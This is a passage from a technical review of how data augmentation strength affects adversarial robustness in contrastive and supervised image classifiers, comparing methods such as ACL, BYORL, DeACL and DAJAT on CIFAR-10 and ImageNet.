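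This result is weak evidence about ACL. With standard linear fine-tuning, the usual form of this robust SimCLR had only 1.97% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 40.44% for ACL on the same dataset with a network of the same size. Changes that improve an encoder with so little robustness might not improve ACL.

Ghofrani and Jamshidi made a second comparison using EMP-SSL, which takes many crops of each image instead of two. Its loss pulls the representation of each crop towards the average for that image. A second term, used in place of negatives, keeps the encoder from collapsing by discouraging the components of the representation from duplicating one another. The adversarial version perturbs every crop separately. Patches were always 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the image, while crops ranged from 9 by 9 pixels to the full 32 by 32. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with adversarial linear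 fine-tuning, and robust accuracy is measured under PGD-20.

| Method | Views per image | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust EMP-SSL | 16 patches | 61.00% | 16.95% |
| Robust EMP-SSL | 16 crops | 76.55% | 28.49% |
| Robust SimCLR | 2 patches | 65.44% | 17.19% |
| Robust SimCLR | 2 crops | 72.86% | 16.81% |

In EMP-SSL, replacing patches with crops of varied size raised robust accuracy by 11.5 points. The crops are milder on average, since they keep about half of the image instead of a quarter. However, an encoder trained only on quarter-size patches is given no whole images before the test, a disadvantage that Ghofrani and Jamshidi point out. The improvement could therefore come from occasionally training on views of the whole object, and not from weaker cropping. In SimCLR, the same replacement made almost no difference to robustness at 8/255, although crops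 were 6 points better than patches against the weaker 4/255 attack.

None of these experiments varies cropping and colour separately within one adversarial contrastive method, so they don't settle which affects robustness more. The limited evidence points towards cropping. Reducing colour changes hardly affected BYORL, while larger patches made robust SimCLR more robust. But BYORL doesn't use negatives, and robust SimCLR had little robustness to begin with, so these results don't give a firm answer about ACL.

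### How large is the effect compared with other changes?

Halving the augmentation strength gained ACL 4.2 points. Several changes that left the augmentation recipe alone gained as much or more, in other methods:

| Change | Method | Before | After | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength from 1 to 0.5 | ACL | 37.62% | 41.79% | AutoAttack |
| Better pseudo-labels | AdvCL | 37.46% | 42.57% | AutoAttack |
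| 40 attack steps in training, not 10 | BYORL | 37.88% | 43.41% | Gowal and colleagues' ensemble |
| 500,000 extra unlabelled images | BYORL | 43.19% | 52.75% | Gowal and colleagues' ensemble |
| A different training attack | Robust SimCLR | 16.81% | 30.84% | PGD-20 |

(The ensemble of Gowal and colleagues combines parts of AutoAttack with one further attack, and is of similar severity.)

AdvCL, a 2021 method related to ACL, adds pseudo-labels, which are guesses at the classes made by clustering the outputs of a separately trained model. When Luo and colleagues switched that model's training data from CIFAR-10 to the much larger ImageNet, robust accuracy rose by 5.1 points. This suggests that better information about which images belong together also helps robustness, whatever the augmentation. Stronger augmentation supplies some of that information through overlap between augmented images.

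The number of attack steps had the largest effect. When Gowal and colleagues trained BYORL with only five PGD steps, it reached 85.26% standard accuracy but only 1.05% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy rose to 37.88% with ten steps, 42.58% with twenty and 43.41% with forty. They attribute the failure at five steps to gradient masking. The network learns to make its gradients useless to the weak training attack without becoming stable, so a stronger attack still succeeds. They also found self-supervised training more prone to this than classical adversarial training.

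ACL also trains with a five-step attack, but it doesn't fail in the same way, since most of its robustness survives AutoAttack, including the gradient-free Square Attack. Luo and colleagues ran their sweep with ACL's usual training attack, so it doesn't show whether s = 0.5 would still be a good choice with a stronger one. Five steps may be too weak for heavily altered views in particular, and more steps might remove some of the harm from strong augmentation. None of these studies tested strong augmentation with more attack steps.

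For the last row of the table, Ghofrani and Jamshidi replaced five-step PGD with free adversarial training. This method uses each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the network's weights, and repeats every batch several times so that the perturbation can build up. With five repeats, robust SimCLR gained 14 points of accuracy under PGD-20, lost about 3 points of standard accuracy and trained in a sixth of the time.

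That result also weakens the evidence for their claim that more crops per image make an encoder more robust. With five-step PGD, EMP-SSL with 16 crops was 11.7 points more robust than SimCLR with two. With free adversarial training, the lead fell to 8.8 points at three repeats and 4.1 at five. Much of the original advantage may therefore have come from a badly trained SimCLR. The remaining lead can't be attributed to crop number alone, because the two methods also have different losses and train for very different numbers of epochs (30 for EMP-SSL and 500 for SimCLR in the first comparison).

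PGD-20 is the safer measure for this study because the AutoAttack results appear to contain errors. Under AutoAttack, EMP-SSL with 16 crops scores 23.93% for perturbations up to 4/255 and 26.57% for those up to 8/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the limit, because an attacker allowed the larger perturbations can also use the smaller ones. The CIFAR-100 AutoAttack figures in the same row are identical to the PGD-20 figures, which looks like a copying error.

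More data had the largest effect on a method that was already reasonably robust. With a network four times the usual width, BYORL scored 43.19% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Adding half a million unlabelled images raised this to 52.75%, with full colour distortion and the standard crops. So robust accuracy under strong augmentation can exceed the level that Luo and colleagues measured for ACL. Weaker augmentation might have raised BYORL's score further, or it might matter less with so many more images. Gowal and colleagues ran the colour experiment without the extra data, so it can't show which is true.

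The type of attack also matters. Gowal and colleagues repeated their tests with an ℓ2 limit of 128/255, which restricts the total size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) rather than the change to each value. Against this attack, linear classifiers on BYORL encoders were more robust than those from their baseline, supervised adversarial training with pseudo-labels for unlabelled images. Against the usual limit of 8/255 per value, BYORL was a few points behind the baseline when most labels were available. The ℓ2 attack is much smaller overall, since changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 gives a total size of about 443/255, three and a half times the ℓ2 limit. Strong augmentation may therefore be compatible with robustness to small perturbations and reduce robustness only to larger ones, but confirming this would require varying s at several attack sizes.

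### Larger images and other networks

The only full sweep of augmentation strength in these studies covers one contrastive method, one network and one dataset of very small pictures. The smallest standard crop contains about 100 original pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, but about 5,000 in a photograph 224 pixels wide. The larger crop may still show a complete beak or eye, so strong cropping could well do less harm on photographs of that size.

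BYORL shows that self-supervised adversarial training works on larger images with strong augmentation. Gowal and colleagues trained it on ImageNet for 300 epochs, adding random blur to the usual augmentations and limiting perturbations to 4/255. With adversarial linear fine-tuning, it reached 65.14% standard and 45.44% robust accuracy. They quote robust accuracies of 39.7% for classical supervised adversarial training and 47.00% for the best supervised method at the time. BYORL was thus less than two points behind the best supervised method in robust accuracy, compared with a gap of 8.6 points on CIFAR-10. However, the comparison isn't matched, because BYORL used a very wide network and the 39.7% was measured with a weaker attack, which if anything makes that figure too high. Gowal and colleagues also didn't vary the augmentation on ImageNet.

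Ghofrani and Jamshidi ran a small test on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. EMP-SSL with 16 crops and free adversarial training reached 46.26% standard accuracy and 13.94% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. The best SimCLR run reached 30.26% and 6.06%. The two methods ranked in the same order as in their CIFAR-10 experiments. However, they used only one augmentation recipe for each method, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of augmentation strength.

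An ImageNet comparison that did vary the augmentation suggests the opposite, though it involved no adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) attacked several published BYOL encoders. Under attacks designed separately for each image, standard BYOL lost 56% of its accuracy, while a version trained without colour distortion and one trained with only crops and colour changes each lost 60%. Under universal attacks, which apply a single perturbation to every image, the losses were 39%, 46% and 48%, respectively.

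Removing augmentations made these encoders slightly less robust, whereas robustness rose when Luo and colleagues lowered s from 1 to 0.5. Çağatan and colleagues call the effects modest and ask for better-controlled experiments. If the effects are real, strong augmentation alone doesn't make an encoder less robust, and the harm in ACL comes from combining it with adversarial training.

Their study also suggests that results for ResNets may not apply to vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. DINO, a self-supervised method without negatives, lost 55% of its accuracy under attack with a ResNet-50 but 42% with a larger transformer. MoCo v3, which uses a contrastive loss, lost 46% with the ResNet-50, 61% with a transformer of similar size, and 51% with a transformer that had about four times as many parameters. Because the transformers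 were more robust than the ResNet-50 with DINO but less robust with MoCo v3, the best augmentation strength for ACL on a ResNet-18 may not be the best one for a transformer.

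## Why would strong augmentation reduce robustness?

When Luo and colleagues raised the augmentation strength in ACL from 0.5 to 1, standard accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. An explanation has to account for why the encoder becomes less stable under attack even as it gets better at telling classes apart. Luo and colleagues propose two causes. Heavily augmented training images look unlike the test images, so robustness learned on the training images may not carry over (the distribution gap). Augmentation can also make images of different classes so similar that no classifier can separate them under attack (class inseparability). Other researchers suspect that matching very different views while resisting an attack is too hard for the network to learn well.

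### The distribution gap

Luo and colleagues measured the gap between augmented training images and test images with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two collections of images without pairing them up. It needs a kernel k, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they differ. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

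where x and x′ are random augmented training images, and y and y′ are random test images. If both collections follow the same distribution, a training image resembles a test image as much as it resembles another training image, and the result is zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.5 among the augmented images, 0.6 among the test images and 0.5 between the two groups. MMD² is then 0.1. If the similarity between the groups drops to 0.3, MMD² rises to 0.5.

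Their kernel depends on the pixel-by-pixel distance between images. They compared the CIFAR-10 test set with four versions of the training set: unaugmented, adversarially perturbed, augmented with the supervised recipe, and augmented with the full contrastive recipe. The contrastive recipe gave a gap about six times as large as the supervised recipe did, and the gap shrank as they lowered s. The trend was similar with a second kernel, which compares images by a trained network's internal signals.

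The gap between the perturbed images and the test set was small, yet such perturbations make an ordinary classifier fail. We therefore can't use MMD to predict how much a given shift will hurt a network. The measurement establishes that the contrastive recipe moves images much further from the test set, but not by how many points this reduces robust accuracy.

To connect the gap with test performance, Luo and colleagues adapt a theorem from earlier work on robust learning. It measures the gap with the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average cost of turning one distribution into another when changing image x into x′ costs c(x, x′). With probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ,

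$$\sup_{Q:\; W(Q, A) \le \rho} L(Q) \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_\gamma(x_i) + \epsilon_n(t)$$

- A is the distribution of augmented images, Q is a possible test distribution, and L(Q) is the network's average loss on images from Q. The left side is therefore the highest average loss on any test distribution within distance ρ of the augmented one.
- ρ is the allowed distribution gap, and γ is a price per unit of change to an image.
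- φ_γ is the loss on a training image after an adversary has replaced it with any other image, minus γ times the cost of the change. The adversary picks the replacement that makes this difference largest. The theorem averages φ_γ over the n augmented training images, x₁ to xₙ.
- ε_n(t) allows for the limited number of training images and shrinks as n grows. It has nothing to do with the attack limit ε.

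The bound holds for every γ. A small γ makes the first term small but raises the second, because the adversary incurs a smaller penalty for changing images.

If γ = 1, the average φ_γ is 0.3 and the sampling term is ignored, the test loss is at most 0.4 when ρ = 0.1 and at most 0.9 when ρ = 0.6. The true loss could be 0.3 in both cases. A larger ρ loosens the bound but doesn't show that test error is higher, so Luo and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the theorem that aggressive augmentation will worsen generalisation.

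The theorem also does not match the result it is meant to explain. It bounds the loss on test images without an attack. If read as a prediction, the growing bound would suggest that standard accuracy is lower at full strength, but it is higher. A slightly larger ρ could extend the bound to attacked test images, but the bound would then suggest that both accuracies fall, and would not explain why they move in opposite directions.

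### Class inseparability

Here, the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single colour value. If a view of a bird and a view of a lorry are no more than 16 apart, the attack can turn both into the same image. A classifier gives that image only one label, so it can't be robust on both views.

Unaugmented CIFAR-10 images don't have this problem. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) reports that the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 54/255. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class is about 56/255. The paper also proves that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest member is perfectly robust to perturbations up to r. For example, an attack of 8/255 leaves a training image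 of a bird at least 46/255 from every lorry, so this classifier still labels it correctly. The proof doesn't guarantee that training a network will find anything like this classifier.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives a larger minimum for CIFAR-10, 0.27 or about 69/255. That figure comes from 10,000 images, excluding duplicates and corrupted ones. A smaller sample is more likely to miss the closest pairs.

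Heavy augmentation removes this margin. Luo and colleagues augmented each training image 50 times and again looked for the closest pair from different classes. The distance stayed above 16/255 with the supervised recipe but was close to zero with the contrastive recipe. They repeated the search in the feature space of AlexNet, an older image classifier, using 20 views per image. The smallest distance again fell markedly as augmentation became stronger.

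The suggested cause is photographs with completely black or white regions. A crop from a photograph of a bird against a black background can be entirely black, and so can one from a photograph of a lorry at night. Changing the brightness, contrast, saturation or hue of pure black leaves it black, so the two views are still identical after enlargement and colour jitter, before any attack begins.

A supervised classifier could label such a view correctly only half the time. In contrastive learning, training pulls its representation towards both the bird and the lorry, as with the shared patch of sky. If both black crops are in the same batch, each is also a negative for the other, and no encoder can push them apart because identical inputs always have a similarity of 1. Suppose the bird's black crop has a similarity of 0.8 to its positive. At τ = 0.5 the exponentials are 4.95 for the positive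 and 7.39 for the other black crop, so the positive's share is at most 0.40 and the loss is at least 0.91.

But identical black crops also occur in ordinary contrastive learning, which does well with the full recipe. If inseparability is what harms ACL, most of the damage probably comes from views that differ so little that the attack can make them identical, such as a crop with every value at 4 and another with every value at 16. The harm must also be indirect, because the test set consists of whole photographs, which remain far apart. A classifier could fail on every dark crop and still be robust on all of these photographs. Luo and colleagues argue that the contradictory examples distort the decision boundary elsewhere. How much they distort it should depend on how common they are.

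### How common are inseparable views?

We can't answer this question from the smallest distance between classes, because a single pair determines it. Luo and colleagues searched 2.5 million views, which form about 2.8 trillion pairs from different classes. Yang and colleagues had the same problem with SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. One image appeared twice with conflicting labels, which alone made the minimum zero, and another image was very noisy. Removing three of the 73,257 images raised the minimum to 0.094, or 24/255.

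None of these studies reports the share of views that lie within 16/255 of another class. The nearest measurement comes from Saunshi and colleagues, the critics of overlap theory, in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022). They took the 5,000 training images of one CIFAR-10 class, trained a ResNet-18 to name the photograph that a view came from, and repeated this for each class. On new views the network was right more than 99.5% of the time. Fewer than one view in 200 was therefore ambiguous, even among photographs of the same class. (This is awkward for overlap theory too, since a view that identifies its source so reliably can seldom match a view of another image exactly.)

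The experiment had no attacker, and a network may well distinguish two views that differ by less than 16. It also didn't compare classes. The crop experiment of Zhang, Wang and Wang did compare them, and 3.6% of the links it found at near-standard crop sizes joined different classes. But those links depend on similarity in an encoder's representation, which isn't the same as distance in pixels. Both results suggest that inseparable views are uncommon, but neither measures how often they occur.

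*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) casts doubt on whether the minimum distance between classes is the right quantity. It compares classifiers trained with different sizes of random corruption. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest when the corruption was less than a fifth of the limit set by class separation, although based on separation alone, accuracy should not start to fall until the corruption reaches that limit.

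*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) measures the total (ℓ2) distance between images rather than the largest difference at any single pixel, because almost any two images differ strongly at some pixel. It averages this distance over near neighbours from other classes. Across altered versions of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the average had a strong positive correlation with robust accuracy. This doesn't prove that the distances affect robustness, because the alterations can change other properties of the data too. Still, a similar average over augmented views would be more informative about ACL than the distance between the closest pair.

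### Is the task too hard to learn?

ACL requires the encoder to give similar representations to an enlarged patch of a bird's wing and a bluish view of the whole bird, and to keep them similar under every permitted perturbation. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that learning representations without labels and learning robustness are each hard to optimise, and that combining them in one training run forces a compromise because they work best with different settings. The paper's method, DeACL, first trains an ordinary encoder and then adversarially trains a second one to reproduce its outputs.

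The DeACL paper tested the conflict by changing one setting at a time in the second stage. With the usual settings of supervised adversarial training, DeACL reached 45.31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard linear fine-tuning. The last column gives the robust accuracy after switching one setting to the contrastive choice.

| Setting | Supervised adversarial training | ACL | Robust accuracy after the switch |
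|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | 34.77% |
| Projection head | No | Yes | 42.48% |
| Negatives in the loss | No | Yes | 34.18% |
| Augmentation | Weak | Strong | 6.93% |

(Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every update, which limits overfitting. The strong augmentation here also includes blur and the inversion of bright colours, so it is somewhat harsher than ACL's.)

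Strong augmentation reduced robustness far more than the other changes did. But ACL reaches about 38% with strong augmentation, so the fall to 6.93% must also depend on something else in DeACL's second stage. The changes to weight decay and negatives each lowered robustness by more than ten points, even with weak augmentation. Some of the 8.6-point gap between ACL and supervised adversarial training could therefore come from settings other than augmentation.

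Zhang and colleagues also applied strong augmentation in DeACL to only the clean images or only the attacked ones. When only the clean images had it, standard accuracy was 74.85% and robust accuracy was 34.47%. When only the attacked images had it, standard accuracy was 79.93%, almost the same as the 80.17% with weak augmentation throughout, but robust accuracy was 7.62%. Either this second encoder was stable around augmented images but not around test images, as the distribution gap would predict, or it never became stable at all. Attacking it on augmented images would show which, but Zhang and colleagues report only the usual test.

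The task can be too hard because the network is too small. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) argue that adversarial training already needs a larger network than ordinary training, because the network has to be smooth around each image as well as accurate on it. More varied images increase the size needed. They think the distribution gap matters too, and is worse for attacked images, because the attack works on pixels and two pictures of a bird may have very different pixels even if their features are similar.

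### Telling the explanations apart

Lowering the augmentation strength s simultaneously narrows the distribution gap, moves the classes apart and makes the views easier to match. All three explanations therefore predict that weaker augmentation will help, so neither Luo and colleagues' sweep nor their annealing can distinguish between them.

Attacking an encoder on augmented test images would be more informative. An encoder trained at s = 1 should be robust on these images but fragile on plain ones if the distribution gap is to blame, and fragile on both if the task is too hard. None of these studies reports this test for ACL, but Addepalli and colleagues ran it for supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their strong augmentation was AutoAugment, a set of operations such as rotations, shifts and colour changes that other researchers had tuned for ordinary classifiers. The figures are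 robust accuracies under GAMA, an attack that gives results close to AutoAttack's.

| Network | Training augmentation | Plain test images | AutoAugment test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Mild | 50.00% | 37.07% |
| ResNet-18 | AutoAugment | 48.11% | 43.22% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Mild | 55.58% | 40.83% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAugment | 53.99% | 48.98% |

Matching the training images to the test images clearly helps. Training with AutoAugment raised robustness by 6 to 8 points on augmented images and lowered it by just under 2 on plain ones, as expected from the distribution gap. But the networks trained with AutoAugment were still more robust on plain images than on augmented ones. Most of their robustness carried over to plain images, and the augmented images were harder. The loss on plain images was 1.9 points for the smaller network and 1.6 for the larger one, which has about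 four times as many weights, so network size doesn't seem to be the main limit.

A second experiment by the same group isolates the effect of optimisation better. They trained a ResNet-18 on four versions of each image, one mild and three from AutoAugment. Robust accuracy was 51.81% with separate batch normalisation layers for the mild and strong versions, and 43.57% with shared layers. When they also removed a loss term that rewards consistent predictions across the four versions, accuracy fell to 4.20% with shared layers but stayed at 51.67% with separate ones. The distribution gap can't explain the collapse, because a quarter of the training images were mild. That made the mixture closer to the test set than AutoAugment alone, which gave 48.11%. The collapse points to optimisation, since the network could learn from the same mixture with separate layers. ACL already uses separate batch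 normalisation layers for clean and perturbed images, but all its views share one strong recipe, so it may not fail for the same reason.

There is less evidence on network size for self-supervised training. *ProFeAT* (Addepalli, Dey and Babu, 2024) ran DynACL++, the annealed version of ACL with a short post-processing stage, on a WideResNet-34-10. It reached 45.50% on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.46% for the published ResNet-18. Supervised training with TRADES gained 4 points from the same change of network. If ACL's problem were mainly a lack of capacity, the larger network should have helped. However, DynACL++ ends its pre-training with weak augmentation, and its settings were chosen for the smaller network. Training ACL at s = 0.5 and s = 1 on both networks would be a fairer test.

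The same study has a result that none of the three explanations predicts. ProFeAT is a modified version of DeACL, in which a robust encoder learns from an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100 with the larger network, switching both encoders' images from mild augmentation to AutoAugment raised standard accuracy from 56.57% to 60.76% and robust accuracy under GAMA from 25.29% to 27.21%. In DeACL, strong augmentation had nearly eliminated robustness. The dataset, the network and the augmentation recipe all differ, so it is hard to say which reversed the effect. The recipe is a good candidate, since AutoAugment never crops an image to a tenth of its area and enlarges the crop to full size. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so extra variety helps more there.

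Inseparability is the easiest explanation to test. Researchers could train ACL at full strength but redraw any crop that is almost a single colour, which none of these groups tried. This would remove the black and white views and leave the distribution gap and the difficulty of the task nearly unchanged, so a large gain in robustness would be evidence for inseparability. If ambiguous views are as rare as Saunshi and colleagues' experiment suggests, the gain will probably be small.

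## Does supervised adversarial training have the same problem?

Strong augmentation can also reduce robustness in supervised adversarial training, but usually by less, and researchers have found ways to make it improve robustness instead. Supervised training doesn't need augmentation overlap, because labels already link different photographs of birds. If strong augmentation still reduces robustness there, adversarial training probably accounts for part of the harm in ACL.

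### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, researchers usually train for as long as they can, because accuracy on test images tends to keep improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. Their wide network reached 56.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped. By the end of training, robust accuracy had fallen to 48.6%, even though the loss on perturbed training images was still going down. The network was learning to resist attacks on the training images in ways that did not carry over to new ones. This is robust overfitting, and it occurred on every dataset they tried:

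| Dataset | Attack limit | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

(These are accuracies under PGD. The final figures average the last five epochs, which on ImageNet differed widely.)

Lowering the learning rate more smoothly made the decline smoother but didn't prevent it. Larger networks were more robust, but they also ended well below their peak. Early stopping worked. It keeps the network from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. With 1,000 such images, a ResNet-18 kept 53.1% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 53.3% of its best epoch on the test set. With early stopping, plain adversarial training also matched TRADES, whose published result had come from an early epoch.

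Augmentation seemed a natural alternative because networks overfit when they can memorise details of their training images, and augmentation changes each image every time the network sees it. Theoretical work had also suggested that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. Rice and colleagues tried cutout and mixup, which both reduce overfitting in ordinary training. Cutout blanks out a random square of the image. Mixup blends two images pixel by pixel, and their labels in the same proportion.

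Cutout and mixup both reduced the decline, but neither did clearly better than early stopping. The ResNet-18 finished training with 51.2% robust accuracy with cutout and 50.9% with mixup, down from 53.3% and 53.7% at the best epochs. Mild versions did not remove the overfitting, and versions strong enough to remove it made the images too hard to fit. Adding 500,000 real images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, helped much more, raising robust accuracy to 59.8% at the best epoch.

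### What strong augmentation costs

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) tested more augmentations, including the colour augmentations from SimCLR. The paper trained WRN-28-10, a wide network with 36 million weights, on CIFAR-10 with and without half a million extra images. RandAugment picks operations at random from a list much like AutoAugment's, and AugMix blends several altered copies of an image. The figures are robust accuracies under the paper's ensemble of strong attacks.

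| Augmentation | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (small shifts and flips) | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| AutoAugment | 50.37% | 56.57% |
| AugMix | 50.12% | 56.62% |
| RandAugment | 47.37% | 52.48% |
| Mild, greyscale in 20% of cases | 51.49% | 58.70% |
| The same, with colour jitter at 0.2 | 51.10% | 58.43% |
| The same, with colour jitter at 0.5 | 49.51% | 57.20% |

The mild figures come from ten runs, which varied by about 0.2 points. Each of the other figures comes from the better of two runs, so the table may slightly understate the losses.

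The last row has the same colour ranges as the full contrastive recipe. It scored 1.3 points lower than mild augmentation on CIFAR-10 alone and 1.2 points lower with the extra images. Greyscale did no harm, so the loss came from the jitter. In BYORL, the same range of jitter strengths made almost no difference. One possible reason is that BYORL needs colour distortion to block the colour shortcut, and this benefit offsets the harm. A supervised classifier has no such shortcut, so it doesn't get this benefit.

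Extra images made the three ready-made recipes more harmful. The loss from AutoAugment grew from 0.4 to 1.8 points, and the loss from RandAugment grew from 3.4 to 5.9. This makes sense if augmentation helps mainly by adding variety, because half a million new photographs already provide plenty. Gowal and colleagues used the recipes' default settings, which other researchers had tuned mainly for ordinary training on ImageNet, and noted that the recipes would need further tuning to compete.

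None of these tests includes the contrastive crop, but Luo and colleagues included it when they ran supervised adversarial training across their scale of augmentation strength. They found that aggressive augmentation harmed supervised training, as it does ACL. This is the most direct evidence that the harm doesn't depend on the contrastive loss. But they show the supervised result only as a curve and give no numbers to compare with the 4.2 points that ACL gained when they halved the strength.

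### Weight averaging turns the loss into a gain

A year later, another team at DeepMind came to a more favourable conclusion. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, combined augmentation with weight averaging. Training proceeds as usual, but a second copy of the network follows it slowly:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1 - \tau)\theta$$

θ is the current weights, θ′ is the averaged weights, and τ is 0.999 (this τ is not the contrastive temperature). Each update moves the averaged weights a thousandth of the way towards the current ones, so they mainly reflect the last thousand updates, or about ten epochs in these experiments. At test time, the averaged network replaces the current one.

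The augmentation that gained most was CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels by area. If part of a lorry covers a quarter of the bird, the label becomes 75% bird and 25% lorry. Without averaging, a WRN-28-10 trained with CutMix had about 52.5% robust accuracy, slightly below the 53.7% with mild augmentation. Averaging added 5 points for CutMix and less than 1 for mild augmentation:

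| Augmentation, with weight averaging | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.74% |
| Mild | 54.44% |
| RandAugment | 55.46% |
| AutoAugment | 55.68% |
| RandAugment without three harmful operations | 56.51% |
| CutMix | 57.50% |
| CutMix and the reduced RandAugment | 58.09% |

Rebuffi and colleagues explain the gain by treating the averaged network as an ensemble of its own recent versions. An ensemble helps if its members are equally good but make different mistakes. The researchers compared three versions from one CutMix run, which had similar robust accuracy. On 10,000 test images, each version made an average of 888 errors that the other two didn't make. With mild augmentation, robust overfitting makes the later versions worse, so averaging includes weaker networks.

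Their explanation, that averaging helps most when there is little robust overfitting, fits the CutMix result but is hard to reconcile with the result for no augmentation. Overfitting should be worst without augmentation, yet averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%, an even larger gain than with CutMix. Averaging probably helps in more than one way, for example by repairing some of the damage from overfitting as well as by combining different versions of the model.

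Their procedure, like ACL's, augments each image before attacking it. They found the reverse order much worse, because pasting a patch over an attacked image destroys part of the perturbation, which weakens the attack.

### Does the kind of change matter more than its size?

CutMix worked best when it altered images drastically, with a window about 20 pixels wide that can cover 39% of a CIFAR-10 image. Mixup worked best when one of the two images dominated the blend, which kept the result close to an original photograph. The size of the change therefore can't be the only thing that matters.

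Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that augmentation for robust training should preserve low-level features, such as edges and fine texture. Pasting a rectangle into an image leaves the pixels outside it unchanged, whereas blending two images alters almost every pixel. They tested this idea by training with one RandAugment operation at a time, at two strengths. Invert, which produces a colour negative, was worst, with robust accuracy 5 to 7 points below the median operation. Posterize, which reduces the number of colour levels, was 4.2 points below the median at the higher strength, and Solarize, which inverts only bright pixels, was 2.2 points below at the lower strength. Removing these three operations from RandAugment produced the one-point improvement in the table above.

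Changes in brightness, contrast and colour were all slightly better than the median. However, the comparison used only 1,024 validation images, so each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. That is precise enough to show that Invert is harmful, but not to rank the milder operations.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) puts more emphasis on the variety of augmentations. It describes a similar experiment on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Almost none of the operations improved robustness when used alone, and three, including Solarize, clearly reduced it. But RandAugment improved robustness, and adding those three operations to its list improved the result further. An operation that does harm when applied to every image may therefore still be useful as one of many.

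The low-level hypothesis also suggests a reason to suspect the contrastive crop. Cutout hides part of the image but leaves the rest at its original size, while a resized crop enlarges the part it keeps, blurring fine texture and changing the scale of every edge. Neither group tested this. Blanking out the area outside a crop, instead of enlarging the crop to fill the frame, would separate the effect of losing content from the effect of changing scale.

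### Separate layers for mild and strong augmentation

Weight averaging isn't always enough. Addepalli and colleagues also averaged weights, but their networks still lost 1.6 to 1.9 points with AutoAugment, whereas those in the DeepMind experiments gained 1.2. The two groups used different networks, learning-rate schedules and training attacks (two steps in one case and ten in the other), so it isn't clear which difference matters.

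Addepalli and colleagues treat augmentation as a problem of learning from one kind of image and being tested on another. They start from a known bound for such problems:

$$e_{\text{test}}(f) \le e_{\text{aug}}(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(\text{aug}, \text{test}) + \lambda$$

Here e_aug and e_test are the errors of a classifier f on augmented and test images, and d measures how different the two kinds of image are. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single network of the given type can achieve on both. More varied training images reduce overfitting, which can lower the first term. Stronger augmentation raises the second term, and a network that is too small has a large third term. This is an upper limit on the error, so it can't be used to predict which effect will be larger, but it separates three things that change together when augmentation becomes stronger.

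Their method, DAJAT, tries to keep the variety and reduce the cost of the gap. It works as follows:

1. Make one mild version of each image and two versions with AutoAugment.
2. Attack each version separately, with two large steps.
3. Pass the mild version through one set of batch normalisation layers and the AutoAugment versions through another, with all other weights shared.
4. Apply the TRADES loss to each version, and add a penalty when the network's predictions for the three clean versions disagree.
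5. At test time, use only the layers for mild images.

The penalty uses the network's prediction for the mildly altered version of an image to guide its predictions for the heavily altered ones. If the network is 90% sure that the mild version shows a bird but only 50% sure for a heavily altered one, training brings the two predictions closer. DAJAT also averages weights and gradually raises the attack limit during training. Although it uses three versions of each image, each version takes only two attack steps, so an image needs six steps instead of the usual ten.

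Addepalli and colleagues found that the trained network's two sets of normalisation layers differed near the input but were similar deeper in the network. This suggests that the first layers compensate for differences in colour and texture, so later layers can process both kinds of image in the same way.

Ordinary training on batches that mix mildly and strongly augmented images gave worse overall results on plain test images than mild augmentation alone. But with separate layers and the penalty for disagreement, DAJAT improved robustness on several datasets and raised standard accuracy considerably. Augmentations that change low-level features can therefore improve robustness, contrary to the strictest reading of the DeepMind hypothesis.

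### Network size and the amount of data

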